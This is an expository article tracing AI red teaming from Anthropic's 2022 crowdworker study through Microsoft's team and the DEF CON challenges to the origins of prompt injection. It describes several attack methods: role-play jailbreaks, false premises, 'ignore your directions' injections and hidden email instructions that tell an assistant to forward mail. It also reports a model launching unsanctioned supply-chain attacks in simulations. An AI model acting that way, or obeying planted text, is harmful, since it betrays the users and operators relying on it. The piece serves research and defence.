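Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft research highlights the need for human expertise in AI red teaming* (2025). The same year, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a widely read report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, called for red teaming of AI systems. By 2020 a growing number of AI companies had red teams, but few developers knew much about threat modelling or attacks on machine learning. Some researchers wanted red teamers from different companies to form a professional community that would publish best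 practices and share its costs, so that smaller developers could benefit. They hadn't settled how competing companies would protect their secrets. They also saw a danger that red teams using the same methods would all miss the same flaws.

Chatbots brought a third tradition, content moderation, into red teaming. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces AI red teaming to this tradition as well as to the military and hacking. Moderators decide what users may post on a platform, and much of AI red teaming involves similar judgements about what a model may write.

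### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail an early exercise at Anthropic that clearly shows the influence of content moderation. Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". Workers chose their own topics. At each turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations.

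Anthropic also used the workers' choices to train a preference model, a second network that scores how harmless a reply is. It then built two safety measures on those scores. In rejection sampling, the assistant writes 16 replies and shows only the two with the best scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training adjusts the assistant so that its replies score well.

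The workers attacked assistants with each of these measures, as well as a plain model and one that Anthropic had prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Each type came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. Assistants with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, though they tended to resist by being evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, even though the prompt had seemed to work well in earlier tests with a fixed list of inputs. One possible reason is that the fixed inputs were less adversarial than attacks by people who could adapt.

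Ganguli and colleagues report that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. But this trend appears only in the preference model's scores, which RLHF trains the assistant to maximise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Their agreement with one another and with the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure, agreement rose to 0.49. They had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and judging some attacks took expertise that a crowdworker might lack, such as knowing whether instructions for making a bomb would work.

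The number of attacks also overstates their variety. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid by the task, so some workers reused a template, asking for insults that began with different letters. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make the models write malicious code, although the models' training data included code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the dataset.

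Anthropic published the data. Ganguli and colleagues said they made this decision "in a vacuum", because researchers had no shared norms for releasing red team findings. They had consulted academics and people from three companies that deployed language models, who generally favoured release. The data could help others build safety filters, but someone could also use it to train a deliberately harmful model, and journalists might pick out the worst examples. Most organisations had strong reasons to keep such findings to themselves, so Ganguli and colleagues asked for a neutral forum to discuss what to release.

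Security researchers had argued about publication for decades and developed some customs for it. But the interviews that shaped Anthropic's exercise were with trust and safety professionals, who protect a platform's users from abuse. Their advice led to warnings about disturbing material and a way to skip it. These professionals were less likely to know how security testers agree on a target or decide when to publish. Coordinated disclosure would have settled only part of the publication question, since Anthropic had made the models and had no outside vendor to notify.

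### What a security engagement involves

A security red team does a lot of work before it attacks anything. For example, if an insurer wants to know whether criminals could steal customer records through its new AI assistant, the insurer and the red team first agree on rules of engagement. These rules set out what the team may attack, what it must not damage and who may publish the results. They also protect the testers legally.

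The red team next defines a threat model, which describes the likely attacker. This might be a criminal group that wants records to sell and has a few weeks, a modest budget and no insider help. A good red team bases the model on evidence of how such groups behave, so that it spends its limited time on the most likely attacks.

During reconnaissance, the team works out what software surrounds the assistant, scans it for known weaknesses and decides which are worth trying before it attacks. Even if the assistant resists every trick prompt, its conversation logs may sit on a server with a reused password. A criminal would attack the server, so the team does too. In their report, the testers demonstrate the flaw and argue that it matters, and the insurer works with them on a fix.

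Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, compare these stages with published research on AI red teaming. The table combines their comparison with Anthropic's exercise:

| Stage in security | What AI red teaming kept |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Missing from the research papers; Anthropic gave its workers instructions and safeguards |
| Threat model | Often left implicit; Anthropic's workers chose their own aims |
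| Reconnaissance | No scanning or analysis of the surrounding software |
| Exploitation | Kept for the model, dropped for the software around it |
| Report | Kept, often as a public paper, with patchy disclosure to the developer |
| Fix | Kept where a lab trains its models on the attacks |

AI labs have an advantage in the last stage because they can use the attacks directly in training, as Anthropic did. This doesn't guarantee a fix, and the RLHF models still produced many harmful replies.

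Security organisations have since included the missing stages in guidance for AI. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its software security guides, sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places an attacker could strike, exploitation, persistence (keeping access after getting in), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The manual covers models, applications and AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf.

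### Two literatures, mostly apart

Sinha and colleagues based their comparison on a systematic review that most of them had helped write, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025). The review came from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University and the home of CERT. It covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming.

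All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None described planning the engagement with the system's owner, scanning for weaknesses, analysing them or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more of these stages, but none described a red team attacking an AI component. None of the 168 papers therefore reported an attack that combined AI components and ordinary software, although a criminal might trick an AI assistant and use it to reach a badly protected server. The review found that the two communities work mostly independently, with their own researchers, conferences and resources.

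*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), also from the SEI, summarises the review's two main complaints, which are that AI red teams attack the model but neglect the rest of the system, and that they don't connect their findings to real-world harm. Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security testing, gives more detailed counts in its summary, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. It reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks and that only eight reported responsible disclosure. These figures need some caution because the summary also gives the share of jailbreaking attacks as 85%, whereas 93 out of 99 is 94%.

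The review is better evidence of what researchers publish than of what red teams do. A lab may agree on rules and a threat model but leave them out of a paper about a new attack. Penetration testers' reports are usually confidential, so a firm could have attacked dozens of AI assistants without adding a paper to the review's count. At least one security team had very likely tested an AI component by 2025, given that Will Pearce and Nick Landers had copied Proofpoint's email filter in 2019.

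Co-authorship could also be used to measure how much the two communities work together. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers, but they compared AI safety with AI ethics. There seems to be no equivalent study of AI safety and security, so the claim that these two communities work separately rests mainly on the SEI review and practitioners' accounts.

### One discipline or two

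Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming. Their main argument is that attackers take the easiest way in, as Apruzzese and colleagues found with phishing, and don't care whether the weakness is in the model or the software around it. A team that tests only one part of the system therefore isn't imitating an attacker. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, and good controls can make a system safe even if one of its parts isn't.

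They add that security already has the rules, tools and reporting channels that AI red teams lack, and that it has adapted to new technologies before, including the internet and cloud computing. Security's reporting practices might have helped in one case they describe. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, takes a similar view. Its *AI Red Teaming* treats the practice as part of software testing, a field with more than four decades of experience, and advises AI evaluators to build on existing methods rather than recreate them.

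Others hold that AI flaws are different in kind and need separate reporting centres and bounty programmes. Developers can usually fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, but after more than a decade of work, nobody knows how to remove adversarial examples from image classifiers. Many harms are also outside a security tester's expertise, since it takes a psychologist to judge how a chatbot should answer someone in distress and a virologist to judge whether its advice would help make a weapon. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* describes attacks by prompt as closer to stress testing, which pushes software past its normal limits, than to traditional red teaming. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* treats the two as separate kinds of test that need different expertise and can't replace each other.

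Sinha and colleagues reply that some conventional security flaws can't be patched either. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder and add other layers of protection. The same approach could work for AI. Sinha and colleagues accept that security teams would need to bring in psychologists, chemists and other specialists, and that some disclosures would take longer.

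Their case is convincing for attacks on deployed products, where there is an attacker to imitate and a whole system to defend, but weaker for harms without an attacker. Sinha and colleagues call emulating an adversary the defining feature of red teaming, and there is no adversary to emulate when a chatbot gives bad advice to a distressed user who asked sincerely. Classifying a test for that kind of harm as a branch of cyber red teaming wouldn't explain how to run it.

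Walsh and colleagues tried a system-wide approach in a war game about drones guarding a military base. The attackers, who knew little about the drones' design, started from the losses they wanted to cause, such as a failure to defend the base. They worked out which mistakes by the drones could lead to those losses, such as not raising the alarm about an intruder, and then looked for attacks that would cause those mistakes. They proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system, 11 were ones the defenders hadn't anticipated and 10 would have worked at least partly. A decoy that drew a drone off its route succeeded. A disguise failed because the defenders had planned a way to identify their own troops. A printed pattern designed to fool the image classifier would need a practical test to show whether it worked. The exercise shows that a red team can find serious problems without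 attacking the model directly. But Walsh and colleagues didn't compare the results with those of a team using the usual methods, so we don't know whether their method was the reason.

### Whether red teaming can show that a system is safe

A third group doubts that red teaming provides much assurance, whoever runs it. Feffer and colleagues found that AI exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. They concluded that treating red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but protect little. A company can truthfully say that a red team tested its model without saying whether experts worked on it for months or people tried trick questions for a few afternoons.

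Even a well-run exercise finds only what its design allows. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that can test its locks or test whether its staff would fall for a con artist. Lockpicks help with the first test but could give the tester away in the second. Choosing the wrong tools for its priorities may give the bank a false sense of security. Anthropic's exercise included nearly 39,000 attacks but still missed a method that its own employees found informally.

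Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook the people and institutions around them. They want red teams to question how a company makes decisions and whether it should build a product at all. This work is more like a devil's advocate's than a hacker's. It is also much harder for a company to buy from a contractor, because an outside tester can report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice but is in a poor position to tell the client not to launch it.

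Defenders of red teaming can answer that it was never meant to prove safety. Companies pay for penetration tests because they find real flaws, although a test that finds none doesn't prove that a network is secure. Even *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* accepts the practice as a small part of a larger set of tools. The sceptics' complaint is therefore mostly about how companies and governments use the results. It is strongest when a regulator accepts "we red teamed it" as evidence without asking who the testers were, what access they had or what they failed to break.

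The sides in these disagreements overlap. Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari helped write both the sceptical paper of 2024 and the 2025 case for a merger. The positions are compatible, since someone who thinks current AI red teaming is close to theatre has good reason to want it to borrow from a more mature practice.

### Microsoft's mixed team and later practice

Microsoft's AI red team combines expertise in security and AI safety. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains how the team records attackers' techniques, the weaknesses they exploit, the impacts and possible mitigations. The impacts may be security breaches or what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, such as offensive content. In one example, a scammer emails hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their messages. The assistant may follow the instructions, so the team has to consider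 the email system and the person reading the summary as well as the model.

The team also found ordinary software flaws. One AI product for processing video relied on an outdated component that attackers could use to reach internal resources without fooling a model. Another of the lessons, "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system", cites Apruzzese and colleagues. The citation clearly shows that the team drew on their research, though the two groups were already connected because one of those colleagues, Hyrum Anderson, had led Microsoft's AI red team.

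Microsoft also has its red team only identify risks and leaves mitigations to product teams, which have the resources to develop them. This resembles the relationship between a security tester and a client, except that both teams work for the same company, which also decides what to publish. In a passage that SC Media quotes, the red team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair until a system can withstand a wide range of attacks. The aim is to make a successful attack more expensive, because no one can rule one out.

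In July 2026 Microsoft described a larger effort to bring in outsiders, the External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Outsiders can supply knowledge that a company's own team lacks, such as what counts as dangerous or offensive in a particular country.

Commercial testing has also changed since Anthropic hired its crowdworkers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the approach of Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. Scale advises clients to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. It recommends testing the model as an agent that writes and runs code, the way attackers use it, and having security experts judge whether the result is dangerous. A model also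 fails if it refuses a legitimate request, since most people who ask for security help are defenders. On 1,849 prompts, the leading open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, produced a violation 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%.

The tools have also improved. Sinha and colleagues complained in 2025 that AI red teams relied on research code that was often unmaintained and ignored the software around the model. By November 2026, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed ten open-source tools, several with releases from the previous three months. One, from the Chinese company Tencent, tests AI agents and scans the infrastructure around them for known CVEs. OpenAI now owns another, Promptfoo. The index hasn't tested how well any of the tools work, but the complaint about unmaintained research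 code no longer applies to the whole field.

Red teams also increasingly treat the model itself as a possible attacker. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues noted the resemblance to an insider threat, such as an employee who misuses their access, but thought that misaligned systems posed very little risk. That judgement now looks doubtful. In September 2026, the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. AISI also has a "Control Red Team", which tests the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

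## The public red-teaming exercises at DEF CON

Companies do most AI red teaming themselves or contract it out, and they decide who takes part and what to publish. In August 2023, AI Village opened red teaming to anyone at DEF CON. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people attacked chatbots from eight companies in what the organisers called the largest public exercise of its kind. A second event in 2024 had fewer participants, a single model and much stricter rules about evidence.

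### A plan from medical device hacking

AI Village is a community of hackers and data scientists. In 2022 most of its members worked on detecting malware, spam and intrusions, and few worked for the companies that build chatbots. At DEF CON that August its founder, Sven Cattell, set up two image generators at a demonstration table and showed visitors how to break them. One visitor typed "good nurses" and accidentally got an explicit image. Cattell thought this typified the biggest risk of generative AI, that an innocent request can produce a harmful output.

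OpenAI's first AI red teamer and a researcher who had red teamed one of the image generators both thought hackers could test such models more broadly. Cattell also wanted to bring more people into machine learning security, which is hard to enter because it takes knowledge of both machine learning and security.

Cattell went for a plan to Beau Woods, who had built a medical device lab at another DEF CON village and persuaded reluctant manufacturers to take part. Hackers in the lab got access to real devices and reported any flaw to the manufacturer before telling anyone else. Once the manufacturer had fixed the flaw, the hacker who found it could blog about it and take credit. Woods gave AI Village the lab's notes and documents.

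The organisers kept the rule that participants report flaws to the maker first, but replaced the open search with a capture-the-flag contest, whose set challenges suit people of different skill levels. They also planned to use locked-down laptops to make participants less tempted to ignore the disclosure rules. They dropped image generators because disturbing pictures affect people more than disturbing text.

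Getting a model to produce hate speech would break DEF CON's code of conduct, so the exercise's organisers asked the conference for permission. To support their request, the hackers attached safety research from an AI lab, the new paper by Ganguli and colleagues on Anthropic's crowdworkers. According to AI Village, DEF CON told them to find some vendors first.

A few vendors were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users then posted thousands of examples of the model behaving badly without warning OpenAI first, and the same thing happened to other companies' models. AI Village promised to coordinate disclosure, but to the vendors' lawyers and communications staff, its members looked like the people already causing trouble. The vendors all lost interest, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the exercise.

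Austin Carson, founder of SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes wider access to AI, revived the plan. In March the organisers ran a trial at the SXSW festival with 30 community college students. It impressed people from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which saw a chance to apply its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful AI. Once the White House was going to announce the event, top executives at each company had to approve it. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* also credits the White House with persuading the companies.

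The vendors obtained two conditions. Participants would not know which company's model they were attacking, and disclosure would follow a process similar to that for CVEs six months after DEF CON, about twice the 90 days security researchers usually allowed. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell told CyberScoop.

### Fifty minutes with an anonymous chatbot

The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Scale AI supplied the testing platform. According to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each person had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, led the design of the challenges. SeedAI brought 220 students from 18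 states.

The challenges ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to invent a landmark. Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 164,208 messages, including the models' replies, in 17,469 conversations, an average of 9.40 each. Cattell's later recap gives an average of 10.29 "turns" per conversation and 8.68 for accepted ones, but doesn't define a turn or explain the difference.

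Accepted conversations were shorter than rejected ones in 15 of 20 challenges. Cattell advised future organisers to limit the number of turns in the easier challenges, because participants who get only one turn per conversation have to try a dozen different ideas instead of pressing the model for a dozen turns.

Hacking experience helped less than one might expect. A security researcher who had competed in capture-the-flag contests for 20 years told CyberScoop, "I kind of struggled." An 11-year-old got a model to give detailed directions to a volcano that didn't exist. Another participant compared the task to social engineering, the security term for tricking people, and found that models tended to go along with a confident speaker.

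Staff from Humane Intelligence, AI Village, Google and Cohere published a transparency report in 2024. The table combines its success rates, as ITPro Today reported them, with the number of conversations from the slides:

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mathematical error | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a landmark | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
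| Grant administrator access at a fictitious company | 1,378 | More than half |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The familiar trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Starting from a false premise worked much better. When one participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's largest iron producer, which it isn't, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

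Accounts differ on role play. ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted well-known versions, such as asking a chatbot to act as a kindly grandmother. But the report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play among the successful strategies. Perhaps developers had trained their models against well-known scripts but not new ones. One student got a love song about the Holocaust by asking a model to play an actor cast as Hitler in a musical.

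### What the 2023 results could show

The percentages are shares of submitted conversations, and people submitted only when they thought they had succeeded, so a rate of 76% doesn't mean that the models failed three-quarters of the time. The rate also depends on how easily a participant could recognise a success. Deciding whether a model has excused a human rights violation takes more judgement than checking a sum, so some of the gap between 76% and 20% may come from the grading. The overall rate is uncertain too, because the slides give it as 45.39% but list 6,384 submissions and 2,702 acceptances, which is 42%.

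Judges also disagreed. When a model rated doctors as more valuable than people in other professions, some judges thought it was describing the value of the work, while Chowdhury thought it had ranked people. Cattell had met this problem at a second trial, held at Howard University in July, where judging some submissions required a cultural background that Cattell lacked.

The data also couldn't show which company's model was safest, because the organisers released the conversations without vendor labels. Even with labels, the systems weren't comparable, because some vendors supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied products with extra filters.

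AI Village later conceded in *Generative Red Team 3* that the contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". The organisers had written the challenges in advance, so a success mostly confirmed a weakness they already suspected.

The transparency report on the contest concluded that ordinary users can mislead a chatbot without meaning to, because they often give it personal details or state a mistaken belief as fact. Chowdhury concluded from this security event that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompt hacks and more about chatbots confirming their users' misconceptions, which can happen without an attacker.

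The event can also count as public education. Singh and colleagues say that one purpose of public red teaming, in its own right, is to raise awareness of how AI systems might fail. By that standard, the participation of 2,244 people is a result even if they found nothing new.

### One model and its documentation

At the 2024 event, participants had to submit something closer to a scientific finding. They attacked one model, OLMo, built and openly released by the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that filtered harmful requests and replies. The organisers wrote a model card, a document stating what the system was for and how well it performed. They paid for flaws, defined as behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, and used the event to test a proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure that Cattell had co-written. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*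 summarised the payment rule as "Model documentation changes -> Bounty paid".

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the organisers' side. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a pool of $10,000. (DEF CON reports $7,850, paid to 48 people.) A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor. It judged whether each flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious, so the number of successful reports is a poor guide to how flawed OLMo was.

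A language model's output is partly random, so a single bad answer may prove little. Suppose a developer states in a model card that the model will refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about any group of people. A tester who asks 100 toxic questions about left-handed people should expect up to five answers even if the statement is true. If the model answers ten, the tester has evidence against it, because a model that refused exactly 95% would answer ten or more only about 3% of the time. But a tester who tried 35 groups would expect about one such result by chance. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and reply, which stopped participants from reporting only the failures.

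Hackers usually accept one working demonstration as enough proof, but the panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because they showed only a single example of a known weakness. This frustrated participants, so during the first day the organisers added $50 bounties for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 bounties for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted so many jailbreaks that the organisers stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day.

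McGregor and colleagues follow one security engineer through these changes. The rejections annoyed the engineer, and later so did the loss of the $50 payments, but after several conversations with the panel the engineer learned to show systematic failures. The engineer won several $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, earning $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. According to DEF CON, the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

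The reports also exposed a problem in how the organisers had assembled the system. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse instead of blocking the reply, so users could still trick OLMo. The panel discovered this only while processing the reports. A model card describing OLMo alone would not have included this problem, which supports the argument that red teams should test whole systems.

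### How one report changed the model card

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for best single submission and described the process in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Shea-Blymyer began with a jailbreak, as many others did. The model refused to answer a direct question about a biological attack but answered after several changes of language and format. The adjudicators suggested improvements, Shea-Blymyer added some statistics, and the report earned a bounty.

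The stricter rules were confusing at first. One of the organisers explained how a vulnerability differs from a flaw and pointed Shea-Blymyer to the paper on flaw disclosure. Shea-Blymyer concluded that the real target was the model card, and that the way to win was to show that a use the card seemed to allow was dangerous.

The card had no warning about legal advice. Shea-Blymyer remembered a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research with bad results, and so first tried to get OLMo to agree with common legal mistakes. It often did, but checking each answer took careful reading. Asking about laws that didn't exist was quicker, because any summary had to be false. Shea-Blymyer posed as a lawyer with a case about food trucks and asked about a fictitious Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation". OLMo gave a bill number and described the bill's contents.

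Eight prompts like this produced false legal information with high probability. Shea-Blymyer submitted them with the success rate of each, and the panel replied that the report was promising but needed 20 different prompts. Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more, mostly by inventing other legal documents, and resubmitted the report. The organisers then added a warning to the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional.

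The 2023 exercise had already exposed the underlying weakness. One of its challenges was to get a model to misstate or invent a US law, and nearly half of the submissions succeeded. The 2024 process added a measured failure rate, a document that the failure contradicted and a vendor who had agreed to respond. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation, which participants didn't see.

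McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning "substantially" reduces the chance of similar harm among responsible users. They give no measurements, and the claim seems optimistic. The warning didn't change the model's behaviour, and a lawyer who trusts a chatbot's citations is unlikely to have read its model card. They are more persuasive about documentation in general. Developers usually promise general usefulness and add a warning after each failure, but they could instead list the permitted uses and treat all others as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think a combination of the two is probably best.

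### The Hackers' Almanack

In February 2025 the conference and the University of Chicago published DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a summary for policymakers of the previous summer's hacking. Its first chapter, "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit," contains an essay by Cattell, who had by then run both events.

Cattell argued that the tests developers run on a model look for known problems, while red teaming is supposed to find unknown ones. No small team can anticipate every use of a language model, and even the largest companies can't afford to test them all. Software companies handle the same difficulty with disclosure programmes and bounties that let anyone report what the company missed. Cattell wanted AI developers to state what each model is and isn't for, agree on standard formats for tests, and accept reports of flaws in the tests as well as in the models. The aim,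 much like that of Microsoft's red team, would be to make attacks "expensive and short lived".

The Almanack's editors emphasised design instead, writing that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". They also corrected Cattell's essay, which had presented medical devices as a model because regulators ask manufacturers for vague "best efforts" before release and impose detailed rules on disclosure. The editors pointed out that the US regulator's guidance on device security runs to 48 pages and includes a lot about secure design.

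There is little sign that AI companies answered the Almanack directly. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* noted that the Almanack was published while companies and the Trump administration were moving away from prioritising AI safety. After the 2024 event, CSET had already asked what red teaming measures, and considered the event's focus on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

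After DEF CON in 2025, HackerOne researcher Bozdemir was more positive, writing in *DEF CON 33* that speakers had moved beyond defining AI red teaming and were trying to make it repeatable and tie it to real risks. HackerOne sells this kind of testing, so it has a financial interest in this view. The second Almanack was no less critical than the first. In announcing it, the University of Chicago (2026) called global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative" and said independent bodies should set them.

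Cattell's argument is strong for a chatbot on a company's own servers, since the company can act on each report. It is weaker for dangers that developers need to find before release, because a public disclosure programme normally starts afterwards. OLMo's developer, for example, can correct the documentation and improve the next version, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Cattell also wrote that participants in 2024 created better tests on security topics than the existing ones, but the essay includes no comparison to support this.

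### After the second event

AI Village announced that "AI red teaming is broken" and planned a third Generative Red Team for DEF CON in August 2025. The organisers had noticed in 2024 that the tests behind the model card could be wrong and give false assurance. This time they intended to pay for evidence that a test was incomplete or contained errors. They also admitted that the format of the findings from the first two events had made it hard for vendors to use them in bulk.

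It is unclear whether the third event took place. Its page still states that it "will run online in about a month", and AI Village lists no results on its page about the programme.

The village's August 2026 schedule had no Generative Red Team. One competition asked participants to build AI agents that attacked targets for them, and another had models playing Pokémon. AI Village also held its first poster session, a format borrowed from academic conferences, with 34 projects. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, known for research on the inner workings of neural networks, co-wrote a poster on how AI agents fail. Shea-Blymyer co-presented another on improving red-teaming reports. Security staff from Anthropic and Google spoke on the main conference's stages. AI safety researchers and hackers therefore still met at DEF CON, but mostly to discuss finished work, and they no longer tested a vendor's model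 together.

The clearest practical effect of the two events was the changes to OLMo's model card. McGregor and colleagues also expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the jailbreaks participants found, but there is no public record of a specific fix. The proposal behind the 2024 event has had some academic influence, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, cites it.

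There is less evidence that the 2023 conversations were used afterward. Humane Intelligence put the dataset online, and the transparency report suggested that vendors use it as a benchmark for measures such as refusals and toxicity. No technical standard or company system card is known to have used the data from either event.

The format of the DEF CON exercises spread more widely than their findings. Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, ran a red-teaming challenge in Singapore in late 2024 to look for cultural and linguistic problems that mostly Western exercises had missed, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). IMDA ran a second challenge in 2026, again in several languages.

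## Prompt injection: from developers' posts to laboratory safety tests

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if its user or developer had written it. Unlike the DEF CON participants, who typed their attacks into chatbots, this attacker may never open the chatbot. Software developers and hackers described the problem first, mostly in posts and talks. AI companies now test for it and publish results in their system cards.

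### Instructions and data in one stream

A developer who builds a translation service on a language model writes an instruction, such as "Translate the following text from English to French", and the program adds whatever the customer types. The model receives both as one continuous text. Nothing forces it to treat the first part as an instruction and the rest as text to translate, so it may follow any instruction the customer's text contains.

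In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) compared this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in a username, and an attacker enters a "username" that contains another command, such as one to delete a table. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison wanted an equivalent for language models. One GPT-3 model already took instructions and input separately, but it still followed instructions hidden in the input. By April 2023, Willison thought an equivalent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build for current models.

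Developers now label the text a model processes to show whether it came from the developer, the user or the model itself. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how well these labels work and found that models give more weight to a passage's style than to its label, according to Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. A model could treat an attacker's text as its own private reasoning if the text imitated that reasoning. When the researchers reworded such text without changing its meaning, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

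In a jailbreak, the user attacks the rules that the developer gave the model, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One of them is a bakery's newsletter, with a line in white text on a white background telling AI assistants to end every summary with a poem about bread. The assistant adds the poem. It hasn't written anything forbidden, so training it to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't help, and a filter for harmful content would find nothing. But if the assistant can also send messages, a hidden line in the next newsletter might instruct it to forward the user's mail.

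### Reported in May, public in September

Jon Cefalu of the AI company Preamble found that GPT-3 was vulnerable to prompt injection and reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Preamble then kept the finding private for 142 days, longer than the usual 90.

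By the time it published, the attack was already public. Riley Goodside, a data scientist, had posted examples on Twitter on 11 September, according to Willison, or 12 September, according to The Decoder. When Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence telling it to ignore its directions and write "Haha pwned!!" instead, it wrote "Haha pwned!!", even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September and argued that it was a form of security exploit, not just an interesting academic trick. Within days, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

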